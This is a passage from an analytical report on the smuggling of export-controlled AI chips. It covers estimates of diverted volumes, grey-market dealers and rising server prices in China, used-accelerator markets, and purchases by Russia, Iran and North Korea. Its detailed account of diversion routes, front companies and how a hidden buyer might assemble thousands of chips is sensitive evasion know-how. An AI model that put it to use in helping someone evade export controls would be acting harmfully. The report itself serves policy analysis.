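The CNAS paper came out before that case, and Grunewald and Fist had to guess how smugglers operated. Besides small dealers, they considered a route in which cloud companies order between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and secretly send on 40 to 99 per cent of them. They put the chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024 at only 20 per cent. The allegations against Megaspeed fit the description closely, and those about Company-1 resemble it, so Grunewald and Fist may have given too little weight to very large buyers.

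### How well the numbers hold up

The detection rate is the weakest part of the case-based estimate, because no one has measured it for chips. Epoch AI chose 25 per cent, partly based on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues, sensibly, that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales.

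If the true total is 530,000 H100-equivalents and investigators have found a quarter of it, about 400,000 remain hidden. That is equal to nearly three more schemes the size of the alleged Super Micro one, or about 225 the size of Hsu's. Suppliers, customs officers and journalists could easily miss hundreds of small schemes, but they would be less likely to miss three more very large ones.

The largest new American case since April, Earthmade, involves perhaps 8,500 chips. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only about 3 per cent to Epoch AI's list. Prosecutors can take years to bring charges (Earthmade's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024), so more cases may well follow. For now, the lower half of Epoch AI's interval is easier to defend than a total above a million.

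A sceptic could also object that most of the allegations are unproven. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. It announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, but one of the Super Micro defendants has pleaded guilty.

A strict count would leave out Megaspeed and, of the Super Micro servers, include only the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Those servers come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and the other cases add about 30,000. Applying the same 80 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent detection rate to this total of 59,000 gives 189,000, well below Epoch AI's lower limit. This count is probably too strict, because the indictment alleges that Company-1 could not store or use most of what it bought, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants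 went to China.

Double counting is a smaller problem. Some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in China were in Super Micro servers, and may be the same ones that appear in the indictment. Epoch AI averages the two halves of its model rather than adding them, so any overlap doesn't inflate the total, but it makes the agreement between the two halves weaker evidence for the estimate.

The list of cases may count some chips twice. The three dealers in press reports may have got their chips from other companies on the list, but they account for only 3 per cent of it. The error would be much larger if Company-1 and Megaspeed were the same company, but Epoch AI thinks they are different because reports name different suppliers for Megaspeed.

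Nvidia used to dispute that its chips were being diverted. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are Far-Fetched* quotes the company's response to reports that smugglers had set up fake data centres to deceive it and its suppliers. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its checks of Megaspeed's inventory had found everything where it should be. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited have since said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

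According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang publicly acknowledged smuggling to China for the first time when he spoke to senators. He also said Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. The earlier denials are therefore now weak evidence against the estimates, but Huang's statement doesn't show whether the total is nearer 100,000 or a million.

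Trade statistics provide a check that depends less on which schemes prosecutors and journalists have found. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a trader has a reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide it from Chinese ones.

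At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal around 94,000 chips. The gap could have innocent causes. China may list a server assembled in Malaysia as Malaysian, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Singapore because it was shipped there first. Even if the whole gap is smuggling, it covers only about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. The rest would have had to take other routes or travel under false descriptions.

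### Why the total says little about one buyer

Two operations account for 89 per cent of the computing power and 83 per cent of the chips on Epoch AI's list. The 12 operations average about 13,000 chips each, but the median is about 2,200. These figures are totals for whole operations, not single deliveries. The list is also biased towards large schemes, since reporters and prosecutors are less likely to notice a dealer who sells 40 chips.

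This concentration matters because very different markets could produce the same national total. Epoch AI's 466,000 chips could have come from six companies moving almost 80,000 each, or from about 150 dealers each selling 1,565 a year for two years. If there were six companies, a new buyer would need an introduction to one of a few people who already had much bigger customers. If there were 150 dealers, a seller would be easy to find, but a single order for 2,000 chips would be more than a typical dealer sold in a year.

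The estimates also cover past channels that may no longer be open. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public, and Megaspeed is now on the Entity List. Epoch AI says the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow. A buyer starting at the end of 2026 can't simply use the two channels that carried most of the alleged volume.

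It also makes no sense to apply the 3 per cent share to other countries, because it reflects China's many wealthy technology companies, its dealers and its traffic through Hong Kong. None of the three estimates includes chips smuggled to Russia, Libya or anywhere else outside China.

Enough chips have been smuggled that a shortage need not stop a buyer who wants a few thousand. A batch of 2,000 B200s is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, which is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total and less than 2 per cent of its lower limit. Finding someone who has that many and will sell them is harder.

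## What can be bought from dealers and second-hand, and at what price?

Most of the sellers that reporters have found in China deal in tens or hundreds of chips at a time. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers there in 2024, and buyers could usually get what they wanted within weeks. Semafor judged the quantities too small for a technology giant but large enough for a research institution or a start-up.

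The New York Times found bigger orders that year. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, traders in Shenzhen said customers often asked for 200 to 300 chips at a time, enough for 25 to 38 eight-chip servers. One trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024. That is about $50,000 a chip, compared with about $37,500 in the servers the Wall Street Journal saw on sale. The buyer doesn't seem to have received a bulk discount, although the $103 million may have covered other equipment too.

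Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting NVIDIA AI GPUs he bought* describes a December 2024 video in which an unidentified businessman shows what he says are 25 smuggled Super Micro servers containing 200 H200s. That quantity fits the usual order size.

Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) describes a $1 billion trade that the Financial Times uncovered that year. The trade would amount to 80 to 120 orders of 200 to 300 chips each, although one dealer's large share of it suggests that some orders were much bigger.

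At the other end of the market, universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips in six months. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports, for example, that a state-owned telecoms institute bought four A100s, and that Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal by remote control. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of these purchases. Some Chinese buyers were still seeking fewer than ten A100s at a time five years after the chip's launch.

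### Middlemen and missing stock

By late 2026, far more people were offering current accelerators than had any. *倒卖B300*, by 财经杂志 (Caijing), a Chinese business magazine, follows a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that someone there had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He went to a hotel where an owner was supposed to be staying and found 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting outside. After two months, he had not completed a sale.

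He came closest to a deal with a seller who had one server ready for delivery. The seller would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later, and the deal fell through.

Another middleman found more machines when he visited three warehouses in Hong Kong in September. He counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. Together these would hold about 200 chips, only about 32 of them B300s. His client wanted four servers with AMD's MI350X, a competing accelerator that also needs a US licence for export to China.

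Larger lots go to buyers with better connections. An employee of a company that buys servers for Chinese clients told Caijing that B300s arriving through what he called regular channels had a minimum order of 128 units, and that such orders often cost more than 100 million yuan. The Chinese word he used for units normally refers to machines, but he probably meant chips. At September's prices for later delivery, 16 servers holding 128 chips would cost about 165 million yuan, while 128 servers would cost 1.3 billion.

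The same ambiguity affects the magazine's most striking example of a successful buyer, a group of private investors who built a data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China. They obtained about 512 H200 units, 64 B300 units and 128 H100 units, and rented them all to a large internet company. The total is about 700 chips if a unit is one chip, or more than 5,600 if it is an eight-chip server. Even the smaller figure is more than most Shenzhen middlemen could supply.

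According to Caijing, the large profits go to companies set up outside China that get servers from buyers on Nvidia's approved list and send them on. Freelance middlemen mostly pass messages between people who may not have any servers either. This agrees with the court cases, in which the largest lots came from server builders rather than small dealers.

#### Whether a seller will deliver

Many offers are for servers that will arrive weeks or months later, and rising prices give the seller a strong reason to break the deal. Suppose a seller agrees to supply a server for 7 million yuan, but its market price has risen to 13 million by the time it arrives. The seller can pay a 30 per cent penalty of 2.1 million yuan and still make 3.9 million more by selling the server to somebody else. One middleman said that this was how servers for immediate delivery reached the market.

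A court may not help a disappointed buyer whose contract involves smuggled goods. Fraud is also common. In one case, a middleman disappeared with more than 8 million yuan that a company had paid for memory chips.

Sellers ask for business licences and bank records before they show anyone a machine, to check that the customer can pay and is not an informer. The middleman in Shenzhen dealt with a supposed buyer from a local fire-safety association and did not find this odd, because buyers used all sorts of company names. A customer with money but a strange cover story might therefore find it easier to buy from these sellers than from Dell.

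### What a restricted server costs

The markup in China was fairly modest until the end of 2025. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* quotes an industry executive who put it at 30 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. When dealers first advertised servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they asked for tens of thousands of dollars above the normal price, according to The Decoder's *Chinese dealers advertise Nvidia's Blackwell processors despite strict US export controls*. That is a small premium on a server worth several hundred thousand dollars.

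Prices then rose very quickly. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, found that the price of a server with eight B300s had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April. The Financial Times reported a price of more than 8 million yuan in June, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). In November, Downing (2026) reported a price of $2.8 million in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026) then reported prices of up to $3.4 million in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

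| Date | Delivery | Price of an eight-chip B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Not stated | 4 million yuan (nearly $600,000) | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Not stated | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Not stated | Over 8 million yuan (over $1.1 million) | About 2 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early September 2026 | In 4 to 8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 2.8 | Caijing |
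| September 2026 | Immediate | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4 | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | Immediate | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Early November 2026 | Not stated | $2.8 million | 5 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | Not stated | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |

Most of the multiples are based on Reuters' US price of $550,000 ($500,000 for late 2025). The Financial Times gives a US price of nearly $400,000, which would make the June markup larger. Most of the grey-market prices are asking prices, and many sellers have no stock. The early September price comes from a purchase contract and includes Chinese tax, so not all of that markup is profit for smugglers.

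Even with these reservations, the change is large. At $3.4 million a server, each B300 costs $425,000, roughly six times the US price of about $69,000.

Reuters' sources attributed the rise up to April to the Super Micro prosecution and a wider crackdown on smuggling, but also to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The price alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Renting accelerators used to cost less in China than in the United States because smuggled chips were plentiful, but by June Chinese rental prices had matched or exceeded US ones, according to the Financial Times. This suggests that supply had become tight relative to demand, but not that fewer chips were arriving than in 2025.

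### The surplus outside China

While prices inside China were climbing, BIS's November rule on remote access left some owners elsewhere in Asia with B300s they no longer needed. The chips had been meant for data centres that would rent computing power to Chinese companies. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of them. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge in offers came directly from the new rule.

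These are the largest lots of current accelerators publicly reported for sale outside authorised channels. But the sellers appear to be legitimate companies, and the reports describe offers rather than completed sales. Duhamel's company and other marketplaces also have more reason than a Shenzhen dealer to ask who the buyer is.

The sellers' asking prices are not public. A lawful buyer in the United States has no reason to pay close to the Shenzhen price, but an owner willing to break the law could compare any offer with what a smuggler would pay. A buyer in another restricted or poorly governed place might therefore have to pay far more than the US price, even if the chips never entered China.

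Dealers in China also supply customers from elsewhere. Stan reports that one Shenzhen vendor sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians as well.

Another large stock is in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were in storage in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. This is more than all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. The US had relaxed its policy on the H200, so these chips are not grey-market stock. There is no evidence that they are being diverted, but one in 300 would be enough to fill an order for 2,000.

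### How new the machines are, and what form they come in

Dealers were advertising Blackwell servers by about March 2025, only a few months after Nvidia began shipping the chips in quantity. An advertisement doesn't prove that the dealer had a server, but the Super Micro prosecution suggests that Blackwell B200s were reaching China that spring.

The B300 also reached China quickly. Nvidia and its partners began shipping it in September 2025, and by the end of the year it had a going rate in China. The first buyers could therefore have had a new chip within about three months of its release. Getting hundreds of chips might take longer, perhaps up to a year, as in the Keelung case.

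Nearly all of the current accelerators in these reports come in eight-chip servers. The one reported exception is the GB300 cabinet in Shanghai, which does not seem to have been dealer stock. The $2.8 million machine that Downing's headline calls a "rack" is almost certainly an eight-chip server, because its price falls between the October and late November prices for one. A 72-chip rack costs $3 million to $4 million even through official channels.

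Smugglers can also take servers apart. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips from servers that smugglers had dismantled abroad (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. If the report is right, buyers at that scale could handle parts that needed reassembly. A smaller buyer would probably prefer complete servers.

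Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) finds that complete eight-chip servers resell about four times as fast as single plug-in cards, because companies usually buy whole machines. Barkr values used accelerators for lenders that accept them as security.

### Who sells used accelerators

Second-hand chips mostly come from companies replacing their equipment. Large cloud firms sell old servers through disposal companies, which test them, wipe the storage and find buyers. According to Hashrate Index, which covers the hardware market, smaller cloud companies are among the main customers. It also reports that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones, so resellers can profit by buying used machines in bulk and certifying them.

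Bankruptcies are currently a less obvious source. Barkr knows of no modern accelerator data centre that has closed for lack of tenants. Blackwell chips, many of them unused, began to appear on the resale market in meaningful numbers in early 2026, but mainly because buyers had cancelled orders or short leases had ended.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the used chips sold each year. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by Standard Mobile Company, values the accelerators displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but it gives no method, and the company trades in used hardware. At $10,000 to $25,000 a chip, that would be 170,000 to 420,000 chips over two years, or roughly 80,000 to 210,000 a year. If most were A100s at the much lower prices the report quotes, the two-year total could exceed a million. For comparison, Nvidia expected to sell more than 6 million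 new AI chips in 2025.

#### Lot sizes and checks

Online marketplaces now handle used accelerators in large quantities. When Compute Exchange opened one in July 2026, it said that buyers' requests ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These requests are weak evidence of how many chips a single seller can deliver, but they show that an order for 1,000 used H100s would not look unusual for its size.

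The company matches each buyer with "qualified suppliers" and helps with logistics. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes a similar service that promises "verified counterparties" and keeps a record of every step. That service offers new, refurbished and used machines, and its sample quote is for eight servers. A buyer who wants to stay hidden would need a convincing front company to use either service, much as they would to buy new machines.

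A buyer of single cards on an auction site faces far fewer questions, but collecting 1,000 cards that way would be slow, and the buyer would also have to find servers to put them in. A better source might be a small cloud company or disposal firm with a few dozen old servers and no compliance department. US export law covers used and new H100s alike, but the server builder that checked the original customer may not know who buys the machine three years later.

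### What used chips cost

Published prices for the same model differ widely, especially for the A100:

| Chip | Lower prices | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $2,800–$4,500 (Standard Mobile Company) | $9,490 (Stoa); $10,000–$15,000 (Barkr) |
| H100 | $15,000–$20,000 (HOBI) | $25,000–$30,000 (Barkr); $25,860 (Stoa) |
| H200 | – | $33,850 (Stoa) |
| B200 | – | $43,860 (Stoa) |

HOBI, a disposal company, gives its figure in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. Stoa says its prices are illustrative and doesn't limit them to used chips. Some of the variation comes from differences in condition and, for A100s, in memory, since an A100 may have 40 or 80 gigabytes. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) found refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s at around $7,800, but warns that such figures are particular sellers' asking prices and may differ from what buyers pay.

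Cheap used chips can cost more per unit of computing power than new ones. At Stoa's price, an A100 costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, while a new B300 server in the United States costs about $27,500 per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the server's components. An A100 therefore makes sense mainly for a buyer who can't get newer machines, has a small budget, or finds a seller at the lower end of the price range.

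This comparison is reversed in China. The Financial Times reported in June that the price of an A100 server there had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 since late 2025. The higher figure is about $88,000, or $11,000 a chip, in line with used prices elsewhere. The B300 then cost about twice its US price. Chinese buyers were therefore paying about $37,000 per H100-equivalent for A100s and nearly $60,000 for B300s. The scarcity premium falls mainly on the newest chips, so buyers who can use older ones avoid much of it.

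### Has the shortage kept old chips in use?

At the end of 2025, used accelerators seemed as though they might soon be plentiful and cheap. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* noted that the rental price of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10. It argued that newer chips would make older ones uneconomic to run, and that the few companies with the power and cooling to use the older chips were often the ones trying to sell them.

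The market has since reversed. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices as AI companies rushed to find capacity. In early September, the hourly price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 within a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which attributes the increase to a shortage of newer chips.

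Resale prices have risen too. Barkr's index compares prices for the same models over time, so a change in the mix of chips on sale doesn't distort it. In March 2026 it was 18 per cent higher than in July 2024, after a jump of nearly 8 per cent in one month. Barkr has a commercial interest in accelerators holding their value, but rental figures from other companies show a similar trend for the months since. By September, even B200s were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier, according to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026).

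High demand also gives owners a reason to keep old machines running. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, found new customers for its H100s as soon as the first contracts ran out. Microsoft's cloud business kept servers with V100s, the generation before the A100, in service until September 2025, about seven and a half years after it introduced them. Standard Mobile Company says that owners who upgrade are already selling H100s from 2024. Some may be, but if owners were selling them in very large numbers, Barkr's index would probably be falling.

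Used supply therefore consists mainly of A100s and H100s. A buyer might find hundreds or thousands of H100s through a broker, but under a strict definition H100s will soon no longer count as current. B200s and B300s reach the same brokers when somebody cancels an order or a new rule makes a business plan unworkable. Those lots can be large, as in November, but a buyer can't count on finding one when they need it.

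### Gaming cards and repair shops

Graphics cards for gamers and designers use some of the same technology as data-centre accelerators and are much easier to find. Some Chinese companies buy them to run AI models that others have trained. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of the H100's rated computing speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

Chinese workshops get round the memory limit by moving the main chip to a new circuit board with room for twice as much memory, which gives a 48-gigabyte card. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware reviewer, reports on visits to independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and modify cards by hand. Such shops can keep old hardware useful and supply small batches, but they can't make new chips.

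The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, needs no such changes because it comes with 96 gigabytes of memory. Its price in China rose from about 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) in early 2026 to as much as 130,000 yuan (more than $18,000) by June, according to Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Its rated computing speed is roughly half the H100's, so even after that increase it cost less per unit of speed than a B300 on the Chinese grey market.

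Neither card has the fast direct links that join the eight chips in an H100 or B300 server. Training big models requires chips to exchange data constantly, so large groups of these cards are much worse at it. They are better suited to running many copies of a smaller model, each on one card or a few. Matching the computing speed of 1,000 H100s would take about 3,000 RTX 4090s, which this report does not count as current accelerators.

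## Have sanctioned states other than China obtained thousands?

Russia has very probably obtained thousands of chips. In trade records from 2024, one Indian company sent it enough servers to hold 8,000 to 9,000. Russia's supply seems to have fallen sharply since then. Nothing comparable to those shipments is on record for Iran or North Korea.

### The Shreya shipments

Shreya Life Sciences is a mid-sized pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, which Sujit Kumar Singh founded in Moscow in 1995. TechSpot reports that it sold about $22 million of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024. In September 2022 it also sent $755,333 of computer hardware to Lanprint, a Russian company that the US later sanctioned.

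The large shipments began in April 2024. Using data from two trade-tracking firms, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, found that Shreya exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between then and August. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported them for about $300 million. The XE9680 is an eight-chip server that Dell sells with either Nvidia or AMD accelerators. The data gave specifications for 998 of the machines, and all of those had H100s:

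998 × 8 = 7,984 H100s

1,111 × 8 = 8,888 accelerators, if the other 113 servers were also full

The H100 was a current accelerator in 2024, and Shreya was moving at least 1,600 of them a month. Shreya's total is about 5 per cent of the 169,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China that year.

At least 834 of the servers originated in Malaysia. India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August, so more than half of those may have gone straight on to Russia. Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* adds that the import papers listed Dell subsidiaries as exporter and supplier. It is unclear whether Shreya bought from Dell or from a distributor.

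Dell told Bloomberg, which published the investigation, that it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and had a strict compliance programme. Nvidia and AMD said they worked with partners to ensure that sales complied with export controls, and acted on any violations. These answers do not explain how more than a thousand servers reached Russia.

### Legal in India

India has not joined the US and EU sanctions on Russia, and its government does not regard doing business with Russia as illegal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *India Was a Hole... "Russia Imports 'NVIDIA AI Chips'*. Shreya could therefore declare the servers' real name and destination to Indian customs. It did not need the false labels and invented end users used in the Chinese cases, at least once the machines were in India.

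The shipments still needed a US licence because they were reexports, but American prosecutors had little power over a company in Mumbai. GZERO Media said it was unclear what the US could do unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to the middlemen.

On 30 October 2024, three days after the Bloomberg article, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Shreya on its sanctions list. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Shreya was listed for sending Russia US-trademarked technology, including advanced AI servers. A listing freezes a company's US assets and bars Americans from dealing with it, and many foreign banks also refuse its payments. OFAC (2024) made an exception for medicines, so Shreya's original business could continue. Shreya was still listed at the end of December 2025, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*.

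Shreya was one of 275 targets that day, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024). *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets* (Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues, 2024) counts 19 Indian companies and two Indian citizens among them. A US official quoted by NDTV said Washington had been "very direct and blunt" with India about the trade.

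### Were the machines real?

Trade data record what traders declare, and inflating invoices is a common way to move money across borders. A medicine company that suddenly exports $300 million worth of servers is an obvious suspect.

The prices look genuine, however. They averaged about $260,000 a server, close to the $273,000 and $281,000 in the Singapore and Earthmade cases. The Indian import records also make it unlikely that the servers existed only on paper, since Dell would have no reason to invoice its own subsidiaries' customers for machines that did not exist. The US government's *OFAC FAQ 1198* (2024) covers a longer period than Bloomberg's five months and refers to "hundreds of shipments" since 2023.

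The last leg of the journey is less certain. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Russia built its AI supercomputers before the invasion of Ukraine and that sanctions have halted its imports of the US chips needed to train AI models. That is hard to reconcile with 8,000 H100s reaching Russia. Chervonenkis, the fastest Russian supercomputer in the worldwide TOP500 ranking of late 2021, had 1,592 A100s. The Shreya servers would have more than 15 times Chervonenkis's computing power.

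Both accounts could be right if the imports stopped after 2024 and the servers went to many different owners. Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so outsiders might not notice a few dozen machines in each. Some of the servers may also have been sent on to another country. Most of them probably reached Russia, but nobody has publicly established who runs them.

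### Russia since 2024

CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) supports both the scale of the 2024 trade and the idea that it has since collapsed. It reports figures from Kodik, a Russian AI business, on servers with graphics chips imported without the manufacturer's consent ("parallel import"). The number of these servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six.

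If these were all eight-chip servers, Russian purchases fell from at least 8,000 chips a year to between 80 and 800. The true numbers could be lower, because the count might include servers with one or two cheaper graphics cards. Kodik's figures are not official statistics, but they fit the Shreya records well.

The fall doesn't prove that the sanctions worked, because Nvidia and the server builders had also become more careful by 2026, and accelerators were scarce everywhere. A dealer who could get $3.4 million for a B300 server in China had little reason to send it to Moscow unless a Russian buyer matched the price.

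Customs records do not make clear what still reaches Russia. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian buyers had received at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). The Shreya servers alone cost nearly three times as much. Yle may have counted only goods declared as Nvidia products, which would exclude Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

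The $108 million does not indicate the number of accelerators, because the products named in the report are Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots and cameras that are far slower than an H100. Ukrainian investigators have found these modules in Russian drones and a cruise missile.

In Yle's data, more than 300 companies had supplied Nvidia products, from places including China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Most appeared only once, and nearly 80 have been on US or EU sanctions lists. Sanctioning them one at a time is slow when a new company can make the next sale. But one-off sellers are much better suited to supplying small modules than to filling orders for hundreds of servers.

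American court cases add little evidence. In the cases that *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes, the accelerators were going to China, while the chips reaching Russia were mostly cheap, ordinary components for weapons. But a lawyer told Gerut that the top enforcement priority was "anything with a China nexus", so prosecutors might have missed a Russian scheme of the same size, or left it for later.

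#### Computing power next door

Russia has also sought chips it would not have to smuggle. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a major AI developer, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to Chinese accelerators. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

Kazakhstan may be more useful. In October 2026, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding said it was ordering up to 300 servers containing about 2,400 B300 chips. A month later, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, were welcome in the Kazakh market. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

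There is no evidence that Freedom's chips are meant for Russia. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. BIS's November threshold for remote access, which also covers Russian companies, is about 300 B300s, or an eighth of Freedom's order. But Russian companies operate freely in Central Asia, and the threshold would not cover smaller rentals.

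### Iran

Iran has announced far more AI computing than it has shown evidence of. In December 2024, Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, said that Iran would open its first data centre for AI chips by 2025. DatacenterDynamics reports that he did not say which chips it would use, and that Iran has long smuggled in computer equipment for the government and for Bitcoin mining.

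Iran's published AI budgets are modest. *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future, cites reports of about $50 million for the initial operating budget and about $100 million for AI development in the year to March 2025. It warns that Iranian conversions into dollars are often unrealistic. For comparison, it puts the United Arab Emirates' AI budget at about $1.2 billion.

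If Iran had spent the whole $100 million on servers at Shreya's average price, it could have bought about 385 servers containing roughly 3,000 H100s. At the highest price reported in China in November 2026, the same money would buy 29 B300 servers, or 232 chips. These figures are upper limits for that budget, because no government spends its entire AI budget on chips, and they assume Iran could find a seller.

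No documented delivery provides a basis for estimating how many chips Iran has received. The Shenzhen dealer reportedly sells to Iranians, so small purchases are possible, but the report gave no quantities. Iran may have dozens of data-centre accelerators or several hundred, but the available evidence does not support a claim of thousands.

### North Korea

There is even less evidence about North Korea. None of the prosecutions, trade records or estimates described so far includes a data-centre accelerator delivered there, and there is no basis for even a rough count.

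A lack of money is probably not what stops North Korea from obtaining thousands of chips. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would pay for many times the 2,000 B200s considered earlier, although the hackers would first have to convert it into money a supplier would accept.

The bigger problem is that the Indian route would be illegal. In December 2017, the UN Security Council banned all member states from supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, including computers. An exporter in Mumbai could openly declare servers bound for Moscow, but would have to hide a shipment to Pyongyang from Indian customs. Some governments enforce the ban poorly, and a few servers could certainly cross the Chinese or Russian border, but many more people would have to ignore a shipment the size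 of Shreya's.

### How they compare with China as customers

| | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on chips received | Estimates in the hundreds of thousands | About 8,000–8,900 in the 2024 trade records | No documented number | No documented number |
| Money | Technology companies that can put down billions | At least $300 million for servers in 2024 | Reported AI budgets of $50–100 million | Large cryptocurrency thefts, hard to spend |
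| Trading companies | Dozens of specialist dealers, plus firms in Hong Kong and Southeast Asia | Importers in Russia, suppliers in India and elsewhere | Experienced smugglers of computer equipment | Covert networks |
| Friendly neighbours | Hong Kong next door | Trade with India and China, open access to Central Asia | Ties to Russia and China, both short of the best chips | Russia and China, both bound by the UN ban |
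| Domestic demand | Very large | Moderate | Small and mostly from the state | Probably very small and entirely from the state |

China's greatest advantage is the size of its market. CNews' *Российский парадокс* (2026) puts the entire Russian server market at 180 billion roubles (roughly $2 billion), less than the $3.6 billion in deposits that Alibaba's unit alone gave Megaspeed. A seller with 500 accelerators has many possible customers in Shenzhen, but in Tehran the government might be the only one.

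Large demand also supports middlemen who can test servers or replace parts. TechSpot cites a 2022 report that 40 per cent of the chips Russian buyers bought on the Chinese grey market were defective. Buying complete Dell servers through India would have avoided much of that risk.

### What a functioning state adds

The Russian government made the last part of the journey easy by allowing parallel imports. A registered company could declare the servers accurately at an ordinary customs post, and a Russian court could in principle enforce the sales contract. A buyer in an area without effective government would have to find substitutes for the registered company, the customs post and the court.

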